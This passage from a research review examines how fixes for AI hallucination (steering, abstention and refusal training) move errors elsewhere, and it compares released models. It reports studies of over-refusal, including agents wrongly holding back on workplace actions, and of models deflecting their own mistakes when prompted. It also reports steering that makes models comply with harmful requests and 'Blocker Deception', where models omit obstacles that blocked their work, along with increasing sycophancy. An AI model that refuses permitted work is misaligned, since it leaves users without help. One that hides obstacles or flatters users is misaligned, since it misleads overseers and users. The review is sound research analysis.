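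Many of the new "abstentions" were also false statements. When given a trivia question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, all three steered models replied that there was no such person, although the answer is Cleopatra. Lim and colleagues count these premise denials as abstentions. Of the steered Qwen replies to questions from the three original datasets, only 28% simply abstained, while 60% both abstained and gave an answer. Nearly all of that 60% rejected the question's premise.

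Steering can also make a model contradict the documents it is given. When Lim and colleagues steered Llama with the SQuAD 2.0 direction alone, the model denied that a passage mentioned a computer network's new high-speed links, although the passage described them. A developer who counted only abstentions would record such replies as successes, even though steering had replaced correct answers with hallucinations.

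Reversing the direction to correct over-abstention would also remove abstentions a developer would want to keep. On unanswerable questions from the three original datasets that the models had properly declined, reverse steering cut abstention from 100% to 10–22%. It also made the models comply with harmful requests. Steering by the same amount in a random direction cut abstention to 58–80%, so steering for an unrelated purpose could also make a model answer questions it should decline.

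### Effects on other behaviors

Steering can accidentally change behaviors other than abstention. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects across 67 behaviors, including conciseness, empathy and disclosing uncertainty. It found directions that reliably controlled about 50 of them in each of three models: Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B.

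For each direction, the researchers generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each of five steering strengths, for a total of about 128,000 replies per model across all directions. Another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, mostly from 1 to 4. The researchers then measured how much each score rose or fell as the steering strength increased.

Side effects were common. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, so steering one behavior changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of steering strengths, and the largest in Gemma 3 4B exceeded one point. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Much of the pattern came from a single trade-off between being elaborate and proactive and being terse.

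The effects often depended on which behavior the researchers steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. A developer who steers a model to admit uncertainty could therefore get less thorough answers, even though a test of steering toward thoroughness would suggest that the two qualities increase together.

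This asymmetry limits the common shortcut of assuming that steering one direction will affect another behavior only if the two behaviors' directions are similar. The cosine similarity between the thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure directions is the same regardless of which one is steered. It therefore gives the same prediction in both cases, and must be wrong at least once when the effects have opposite signs. The best similarity measure that Ong and colleagues tried explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

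Their alternative treats the behavior that the developer steers differently from the behavior that might change. It predicts the effect of steering behavior *i* on behavior *j* as

$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

The matrix *W* estimates how a push along *v*ᵢ changes by the time it reaches a later layer. The vector *r*ⱼ comes from a probe that detects behavior *j* at that layer. Swapping the two behaviors gives a different number, so the method can predict opposite effects. Training the method takes only about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary replies and no steering.

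Among the 10% of effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. That makes the method useful for deciding which side effects to test first, but it would still get the sign wrong for about one in four of these effects.

The measurements rely heavily on a language model's judgment. A second model ranked replies very similarly, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviors by hand, the rankings met the team's standard for agreement on only four. The study shows how widely steering's effects can spread, but it didn't measure factual accuracy directly, so it doesn't show how many new hallucinations steering causes.

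### Changing the push as the model writes

A fixed push is the simplest kind of steering and probably not the best. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACESTEER*, trained a small network to compute a new steering direction at each step, along with a gate that sets the strength of the push. They built it for diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, the network compares the previous draft with the model's current activations. The strength depends on how uncertain the draft was and how far the process has gone.

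The network learned from 572 TruthfulQA questions with true answers. On 122 others, it made two models both more truthful and more informative:

| | True answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B: unsteered | 49.2% | 82.0% |
| LLaDA 8B: one fixed direction | 50.0% | 84.4% |
| LLaDA 8B: TraceSteer | 57.4% | 89.3% |
| Dream 7B: unsteered | 49.2% | 70.5% |
| Dream 7B: one fixed direction | 54.1% | 74.6% |
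| Dream 7B: TraceSteer | 58.2% | 83.6% |

More abstention alone can't explain these gains, because evasive answers would have lowered the second column. The gains amount to 10 more true answers for LLaDA and 11 for Dream, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. They also depended on the gate that controls steering strength. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a fixed strength, truthfulness fell to 45.9% for LLaDA and 47.6% for Dream, below the unsteered models.

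TraceSteer, trained only on TruthfulQA, also improved both models on five other benchmarks covering common sense, reading comprehension and academic knowledge. This is the most encouraging evidence that steering can do more than change a threshold. However, all five benchmarks are multiple choice, and none tests whether the model invents facts in free text or knows when to abstain.

In a separate comparison, TraceSteer raised LLaDA's score on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, from 64% to 95%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt alone raised the score to 85%, so much of the gain may come from better understanding of the task rather than better recall.

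TraceSteer is also closer to fine-tuning than to the simpler method of adding one average direction, because its network adds 269 million trained parameters to LLaDA and needs a collection of true answers to learn from.

### Steering only when a detector fires

A simpler way to protect good answers is not to steer them. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to honesty in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B roles in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect when the user asked. A classifier trained on 50 such scenarios learned a direction from dishonest to honest activations and a boundary, *m*, between them.

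As the model writes each word, the method measures how far its activations lie along the honest direction, ρ = *h* · *v̂*, and steers only if they fall short of the boundary:

$$h\;\rightarrow\;\begin{cases}h+(s-\rho)\,\hat v & \text{if }\rho<m\\[2pt] h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The target, *s*, is a value typical of honest replies. A second version reflects activations across the boundary, so the further an activation falls short of it, the more it moves.

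A fixed push and both conditional methods made the models much more honest when a prompt told them to deceive. The fixed push lowered Llama's scores on all three tests of general ability and made the models repeat themselves more in long conversations. The reflecting version preserved Llama's scores best.

The version with a fixed target depends heavily on its detector. Steering Llama toward honesty this way lowered the model's general ability because activations from ordinary, harmless text often lay near the detector's boundary or on the wrong side of it, so the detector fired when nothing was wrong. In a system designed to make models abstain, such false alarms would make them abstain too often.

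The honesty direction transferred well. On MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy, the two conditional methods raised Llama's score from 54% to 81% and 76%. They also worked on a model that further training had made less honest. Other researchers have found that prompting or fine-tuning works better than steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the choice of training data and layer.

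Their results are only indirectly relevant to hallucination. A model that hides a mistake described in its prompt has access to the truth, and so does a model that has learned Greenland's national animal but names the wrong one. But if a model never learned a stranger's birthday, making it more honest would help only if it recognized that it lacked the answer.

For errors on known facts, a detector wouldn't have to be very accurate to make steering worthwhile. In the earlier example, Llama lost three times as many right answers as it gained when every answer was steered. The gains would equal the losses if the detector flagged wrong answers at three times the rate of right ones and steering worked equally well on the flagged answers.

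A detector based on the model's own confidence would miss many of these errors. Simhi and colleagues found that 9–43% of errors on known facts came with high confidence, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of confidence. Probes of the model's activations detected more of these confident errors. In another test, probes trained on errors from one style of prompt worked almost as well on errors from other styles. But each model needs its own probe, because two models mostly made errors on different facts, even among the known facts they shared.

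## Refusal training and factual abstention

The fixes discussed so far are meant to stop a model from answering when it lacks the answer, while refusal training targets harmful requests. The user gets a polite non-answer in both cases, and training either behavior can change the other. But training a model to refuse doesn't reliably improve its judgment of what it knows.

### Refusing what the model knows

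Developers typically fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. Many also run classifiers, which are separate programs that can block a request regardless of how the model would have responded.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds 213 sets of four closely matched requests to compare refusal with abstention. One template asks how to find a target's phone number. The model should abstain if the target is fictional, because there is no number to find, and refuse if the target is real and sensitive. The other two versions use targets that the model can safely answer about.

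Whether a model should refuse depends only on the request, so the same refusal example suits every model, whereas an "I don't know" label on a trivia question is correct only for models that don't know the answer.

Refusal training prevents fabrication in the area it covers. A chatbot that refuses all questions about drug doses can't invent one, but it also withholds doses it would have given correctly. The boundaries of the area are hard to control. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) tested prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as ways to make models decline questions about a chosen concept. On the concept itself, prompting and steering worked better than fine-tuning, but their effectiveness dropped by 21–26% on narrower concepts within it, compared with 7% for fine-tuning. They also caused more over-refusal than fine-tuning.

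Outside the refused area, training can cost a model correct answers without making the rest more reliable. Son and colleagues trained three models on FalseReject, a dataset meant to teach refusals without making models refuse harmless requests, then tested them on TriviaQA:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 63% → 49% | 20% → 19% | 17% → 32% | 76% → 72% |
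| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% → 39% | 30% → 21% | 25% → 40% | 60% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68% → 45% | 20% → 13% | 12% → 42% | 78% → 78% |

All three models declined far more of these ordinary trivia questions after safety training. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have worked better for Llama and about as well for Gemma. Only Qwen's remaining answers became noticeably more reliable. Llama also lost 6 points on MMLU and Gemma lost 15, so part of their loss on the trivia questions may come from general damage rather than caution.

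*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* suggests why refusal training is a poor way to teach abstention. In models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, one direction in the activations separates answerable math and code problems from impossible ones, but it is almost unrelated to the direction for safety refusal. Strengthening refusals therefore may not help a model act on the signal that a problem is impossible.

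### Over-refusal, then and now

A question about how to kill a frozen computer program contains a violent word but no harmful intent. XSTest, the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal, has 250 handwritten safe prompts with similarly misleading cues. OR-Bench expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OR-Bench found a positive correlation between safety and over-refusal across 32 models.

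Over-refusal comes partly from the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* separates a typical training response into a stock refusal and the reason for it. The stock refusals led models to rely on superficial cues, while training on the reasons alone reduced over-refusal and kept safety comparable. In abstention training, the stock answer "I don't know" could likewise teach models to rely on superficial cues.

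XSTest is now too easy to reveal much. When Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026, they refused only 0.4–2.8% of its prompts, but 15–45% of those in FalseReject. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the rates were:

| | Refused by the model |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 9.9% |
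| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% |

Opus 5's 6.2% figure excludes another 17.4% of prompts that a classifier blocked. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes its over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model, which is consistent with the 6.2% but doesn't reflect what a user would experience on these prompts. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that the model's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses and are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

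Refusal rates also depend heavily on who chose the prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of Anthropic's own benign requests in 2025, up from 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*. In *RefusalBench*, 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same 141 prompts about protein design.

As with abstention, a model can refuse often without refusing the right requests. Weidener and colleagues therefore matched benign prompts with riskier ones and scored each model using Youden's *J*, here the share of the riskiest prompts refused minus the share of benign ones refused. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.79, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting risky prompts.

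Agents can over-refuse too. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which tests whether agents proceed with workplace actions, models wrongly held back in 28.1% of cases where they should have acted and wrongly proceeded in 1.0% of cases where they should have stopped. Liu and colleagues found the opposite bias with AGENTABSTAIN, so one agent benchmark isn't enough to establish which error is more common.

### When a truthfulness fix weakens refusals

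Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, examined two methods for making models more truthful, Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX. TruthX shifts activations along a learned "truthful" direction. Both methods raised Llama 3 8B's score on TruthfulQA but also made it comply with more harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and StrongReject.

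With Inference-Time Intervention, three larger models from the Llama 2 chat family also gave unsafe responses, to 9–26% of AdvBench requests and 8–24% of StrongReject requests. The 70-billion-parameter model gave them more often than the 13-billion one on AdvBench and less often on StrongReject. The paper doesn't give these models' rates without the intervention, so the size of the increase is unclear.

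Mahmoud and colleagues also steered Llama 3 8B toward truthfulness along a single direction, at several strengths:

| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe responses, AdvBench | Unsafe responses, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

No setting gave a substantial gain in truthfulness without a large loss of safety. Strong steering can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to truthfulness, and the study doesn't compare these results with equally strong steering in random directions. But the model's accuracy rose as its refusals fell, so it was not simply breaking down.

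Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss to shared attention heads. They estimated how much each head contributed to wrong answers and to refusals, and found notable overlap between the two groups of heads. Reducing the influence of heads that produce falsehoods therefore also weakened some that support refusal. Lim and colleagues likewise found that suppressing abstention weakened safety refusals.

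Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can cause a smaller loss of the same kind. To prevent it, Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find internal features associated with refusal but not with hallucination. They then removed from each training update, *g*, the part that would change those features:

$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi_{\text{refusal}}(g)$$

Here Π is the projection onto the refusal features. They tested this constraint by training Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions:

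| | Accuracy on the trained task | Unsafe responses, AdvBench | Unsafe responses, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.2% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 80.8% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With the constraint | 82.7% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, is the more demanding comparison. The constraint produced about 12 fewer unsafe responses than LoRA per 500 AdvBench requests, but average accuracy across seven tests was about a point lower. The paper emphasizes a 19-point gain in average accuracy over ordinary fine-tuning, but its individual scores imply a gain of about 6 points. On Qwen2.5 7B, the constraint reduced unsafe StrongReject responses from LoRA's 3.2% to 1.6%.

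The constraint is a promising way to protect refusals during fine-tuning. However, Mahmoud and colleagues didn't apply it to Inference-Time Intervention or TruthX, and nobody has shown that it repairs the damage from these truthfulness methods.

### How much the two behaviors share

Li and Gu found no such damage after their training on the payphone problem. Qwen3 4B refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and still refused no harmless ones. The test had 128 requests, apparently half of them harmful, so the improvement amounts to about three requests. Li and Gu also found that the update that teaches abstention was almost unrelated to one that teaches safety refusal, with a cosine similarity of −0.03.

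In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan (2026) also found little overlap between safety refusal and abstention in Llama 3.1 8B. The directions for the two behaviors had an average cosine similarity of 0.05 across layers and a maximum of 0.18. An intervention that cut safety refusals from 98% to 16% raised abstention from 82% to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Son and colleagues reached a different conclusion using their matched requests. At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across six models. The directions diverged mainly in the last layers, where one favored words about availability and the other favored words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to declining, then specifies the reason.

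The choice of prompts probably explains part of the disagreement. Son and colleagues' abstention prompts cover subjects such as fraud and surveillance, so models may have declined some of them for safety reasons too, which would exaggerate the overlap. Loosely matched prompts can have the opposite effect, because differences in topic and style may hide what the two behaviors share. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* found that closely matched pairs produced directions that gave more control over Qwen3 4B than pairs from separate datasets did. Steering for any one of ambiguity, missing knowledge or safety also affected the other two.

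Low similarity between directions wouldn't rule out side effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off with over-refusal.

Training results are more directly useful to a developer than similarities between directions. Son and colleagues trained their three models to abstain, to refuse, or to do both in either order, and measured how many harmless XSTest requests they refused:

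| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 35% | 83% |
| Abstention only | 60% | 55% | 69% |
| Safety only | 12% | 20% | 80% |
| Abstention, then safety | 15% | 18% | 32% |
| Safety, then abstention | 75% | 66% | 84% |

Abstention training alone made Llama and Qwen refuse many more harmless requests, even though its examples were about missing knowledge. The order of abstention and safety training mattered a great deal. When safety training came last, Gemma's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 20% to 9%, while its right answers fell by less than a percentage point. This is likely because the safety training used FalseReject, which includes harmless requests that look harmful, so training on it last corrects some of the excess caution from abstention training.

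The exact rates deserve some caution. Son and colleagues report that the original Llama 3 8B refused only 21% of AdvBench requests, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues found that the same model responded unsafely to fewer than 1%. Some replies can be neither refusals nor unsafe, but they may not explain such a large gap.

### Testing for the side effect

A fix is most likely to disturb refusals when it changes a model's general readiness to answer. Strong steering does this, and abstention training after safety training can do it too. The risk appears lower when a brief update targets a specific failure, as in Li and Gu's experiment, or when developers repeat safety training afterward. However, each of these findings comes from a single study of small models.

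A developer can check whether a hallucination fix moves errors elsewhere by testing the model before and after the fix on harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, answerable questions and unanswerable questions. The harmful set has to be large enough to detect small changes. For example, LoRA fine-tuning raised Llama's unsafe responses on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.9%, which would add only one or two failures in a test with 64 harmful requests.

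The reason a model gives for declining also matters. If a user asks for a fictional person's phone number and the model says the number is private, the reply counts as a success in a simple tally of refusals, but it falsely implies that the person exists.

Developers should also test the model with its classifiers switched off. A classifier may block requests that the model no longer refuses, which would hide the model's failure to refuse until someone uses it without the classifier.

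## What released models show across benchmarks

Most of the studies so far changed one thing in a small open model and measured the effects. The leading commercial models are much larger, and their developers have tried for years to make them hallucinate less, so their scores are a natural test of whether improvement is general. If it is, newer models should be better at recalling facts, reading documents, writing long answers, and doing tasks nobody tuned them for.

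Comparing released models can show which errors became rarer or more common, but it can't isolate the cause, because developers change many things between models and rarely disclose which fixes they used. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reports fewer hallucinations, better instruction following, less sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and better answers about health, and introduces a new method of safety training. GPT-5 might hallucinate less because of abstention training, the new safety training or greater knowledge.

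### Two small models from 2025

OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which Kalai and colleagues used to criticize accuracy rankings, are an early example. Their SimpleQA results, with the hallucination rates worked out from them, were:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |

For every 1,000 questions, GPT-5-mini gave 560 fewer wrong answers and 46 fewer right ones than o4-mini. It mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to guess, the two got nearly the same share right, so GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to contain more knowledge than o4-mini.

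The comparison doesn't show that OpenAI taught GPT-5-mini a new ability. Since o4-mini almost never abstained, its results don't rule out an equal ability to identify doubtful answers. The test also contains only short factual questions, so it can't show whether GPT-5-mini does worse on other tasks.

### Accuracy and guessing in autumn 2026

AA-Omniscience consists of harder questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. In November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero on its main index, which is based on right answers minus wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026, the best score was 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. That version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the true improvement is probably larger.

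More abstention can't explain all of this improvement. A model that scores about zero gives about as many wrong answers as right ones, so it can't have got much more than half of the questions right. Several of the 2026 leaders got 59–68% right on the harder version, so they must also be answering more questions correctly.

Released models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Carbon's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

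These rates mean little without accuracy, which can be worked out from a model's score, *S*, and its hallucination rate, *H*, both written as fractions:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{S+H}{1+H}$$

For Opus 5.5, this gives (0.48 + 0.50)/1.50, or about 65%. The entries marked "about" in the table come from the same kind of calculation:

| Model and effort setting | Score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
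|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 46 | under 50% | under 5% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | – | – | – | 59% |

(Argon's score can't be above 46 because it wasn't among the top three.)

Among the first four models, those that got more questions right also had higher hallucination rates. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard but gave a wrong answer to roughly two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. A user choosing by hallucination rate alone would pick Argon, which got fewer than half of the questions right.

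Opus 5.5 gave about 20 more answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but right answers made up only about a third of the difference. Opus 5.5 is therefore the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. Two equally capable models could differ in this way if one were more willing to answer when unsure. Showing that Carbon is better at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't would require comparing the two models when they answer the same share of questions.

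The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't enough to work out how many questions the model got wrong. It would have got about 21% wrong if it got 65% right, as Opus did, but nearly 30% wrong if it got only 50% right.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, November 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for Carbon on the same version of the test, but doesn't give an effort setting. Artificial Analysis' own figure for Carbon at high effort is 11%. Voss may have confused Carbon with Argon, or divided Carbon's wrong answers by all questions, which would give about 4.6%. Only the 11% figure is comparable with the other models' rates.

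A very weak model can have the lowest hallucination rate. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, at 1%. To get that rate, it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. That is useful behavior, but a model so small can't have stored many expert facts.

Two other possible explanations for the scores look less important. One is that developers may have trained their models on the test's public questions, but across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of only 0.2 points. The other is that effort settings vary, with the Gemini models at "high" and the Claude models at "max". On the earlier leaderboard, though, raising GPT-6 Astra's effort from high to extra high only lowered its score from 44 to 43.

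A company's strengths can also change within a year. In November 2025, Anthropic led the test because its model hallucinated less, while OpenAI and xAI did well because their models were more accurate. A year later, Anthropic's models had the highest accuracy and Google's had the lowest hallucination rates among the leaders. Anthropic's 2026 hallucination rates don't suggest that it had a lasting fix for guessing in 2025, although the questions also changed.

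Developers' own figures can differ greatly from those of outside evaluators. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies but 2% in a copy from about three hours later. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance users could get. The reduction in hallucinations from Sol to Astra was therefore 66% in the first version of the page and 79% in the later one. Neither of the rates for Astra is comparable with the 59% that Artificial Analysis reported for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, because Artificial Analysis chose difficult questions and counts only those that a model didn't get right.

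### Memory, documents and images

A model that recalls facts well might still misread a document. Google's FACTS benchmark tests these skills separately, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the scores of three models from 2025. In the table, "memory" means short factual questions without search, and the average is the plain mean of the four parts:

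| | Memory | Web search | Supplied documents | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 51.3% |

The models ranked in nearly the same order on each benchmark, but the gaps between them varied greatly. Gemini beat GPT-5 by 21 points on memory but was slightly behind it on supplied documents. Opus trailed Gemini by 46 points on memory but only 7 on documents. So a large advantage in recalling facts brought little or no advantage in answering from supplied documents. Search narrowed the gap between Gemini and Opus to 11 points, as one would expect when the models can look up what they don't remember.

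Opus 4.5 answered 30.6% of the memory questions correctly, but it may have abstained on many of the rest rather than answering them wrong. A low FACTS score also doesn't predict failure in long answers. With web search, Opus 4.5 made fewer unsupported claims on HalluHard than GPT-5.2, a newer relative of the model that beat Opus on every part of FACTS.

In long creative or personal writing, some models have barely improved. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) checked AI-written autobiography, generated in July and August 2025, against the documented record of the life it described. The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same prompt and template for 60 sampled days, with a quotation for each day but no other record of what had happened. Both models' entries failed verification on all 60 days, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the 2025 results.

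This test is unusually harsh because the prompt asks for a scene but supplies almost no facts. A model could succeed only by declining, asking for information or writing very little. Because each account of a day is scored only as a pass or fail, the results also can't show whether the newer models invented fewer details. Still, users do ask for such writing, and a model that properly abstains on a direct question about someone's birthday may invent an entire day when asked for a story about it.

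### Getting easy questions right every time

Most hallucination tests ask each question only once, so they can't measure whether a model would give the same answer again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on November 24, tested 18 models for consistency on elementary tasks. In one task, the model gets a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

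The exam has 544 prompts in groups of four closely related variants. The five best models got 96–98% of single attempts right, and given four attempts they could solve every group. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Among 12 models they compared in more detail, consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

Small error rates add up quickly. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent attempts will get at least one wrong about 11% of the time. This matters most in automated work, where nobody may check the output before the next step uses it.

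Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. Yet Astra guessed on 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer correctly. These results are compatible because nearly every leading model can do the reliability test's tasks, so a model rarely needs to abstain, whereas AA-Omniscience has many questions that a model should decline to answer. A company that chose Astra for its reliability on easy tasks could still get many invented answers to obscure questions.

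Images were a particular weakness for models on both Google benchmarks. On FACTS, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 scored lowest on images, and Opus 4.5 scored lower only on memory. On Humanity's First Exam, visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Progress on written facts therefore hasn't fully carried over to images, although many of these visual errors are failures of perception, which abstention training and document retrieval don't address.

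The exam's scores overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, so they don't estimate how often a typical user would encounter such failures. Kelly and colleagues began with AI blunders that had spread on social media, then wrote new prompts in the same areas. They kept a prompt only if one or more of five earlier models failed it at least once in four attempts, and only if such a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This selection helps the exam find remaining weaknesses.

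### Which failures have faded

Differences between a few models on a few tests could be due to chance. In a larger comparison, *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of that period. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less remained.

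| | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Invented references, miscounted letters, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | Hallucinations in niche subjects, invented software packages |
| Persisting | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | Praise that follows the user's preference |

The clearest success is with references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely invented a reference, though some other models still do. This doesn't show that the real references supported the claims attached to them. On HalluHard, GPT-5.2 still made claims that its references didn't support, even after web search had removed most of its faulty references.

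Hallucinations in niche subjects became less common but didn't disappear. That fits Kalai and colleagues' theory, which predicts persistent errors on facts that appear only once in the training text. Most published works appear in several places, so a larger model is more likely to memorize them. This suggests that accuracy improves broadly but unevenly, and improves last on the rarest facts.

Models have become more likely to praise something because the user likes it, but they now rarely abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. These results don't support the general conclusion that models now invent less but flatter more. The increase in such praise is still a concern for accuracy, since a user who asks for an opinion may get an unsupported one.

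"Expired" describes the overall trend, so an effect can expire and still be strong in particular models. Most of the 50 effects had disappeared or shrunk substantially within 15 months of publication, which affects how much weight to put on older experiments. Many of the controlled studies of fine-tuning and steering used models such as Llama 3 8B, which are older and much smaller than the current leading models, so the size of the losses they found may not apply to a new model.

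### Fewer improper actions, more omissions

One recent result looks more like an error that moved. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

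An omission isn't always a hallucination. If an agent can't open a sales file, its summary of the other files may still be accurate. But if the agent presents that summary as covering all sales, it has made an unsupported claim, and a test that checks each sentence against the available files might miss it. The user would be worse off than with a plain refusal, because the summary gives them no reason to check for missing data.

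One possible explanation is that training against improper actions taught the models to avoid one visible failure without teaching them to report others. Another is that the models were trained to write less. OpenAI advertises that both use fewer output tokens, the pieces of text a model writes, and a model trained this way may leave out obstacles along with other details. Some scores will also get worse by chance when developers run many tests on a new model.

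The same problem applies to the decline in invented references and the rise in praise that follows users' preferences. Both trends appeared across the same generations of models. Fixing the references could have caused the increase in praise, but references could also have improved because models grew larger, while praise increased because developers rewarded replies that users liked. Neither pair of results includes a version of the model that received the first change without the second.

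Developers could provide much better evidence by testing a model before and after a single stage of training, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with the published stages of Tülu 3. In OpenAI's results, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can often report an obstacle but don't do so by default.

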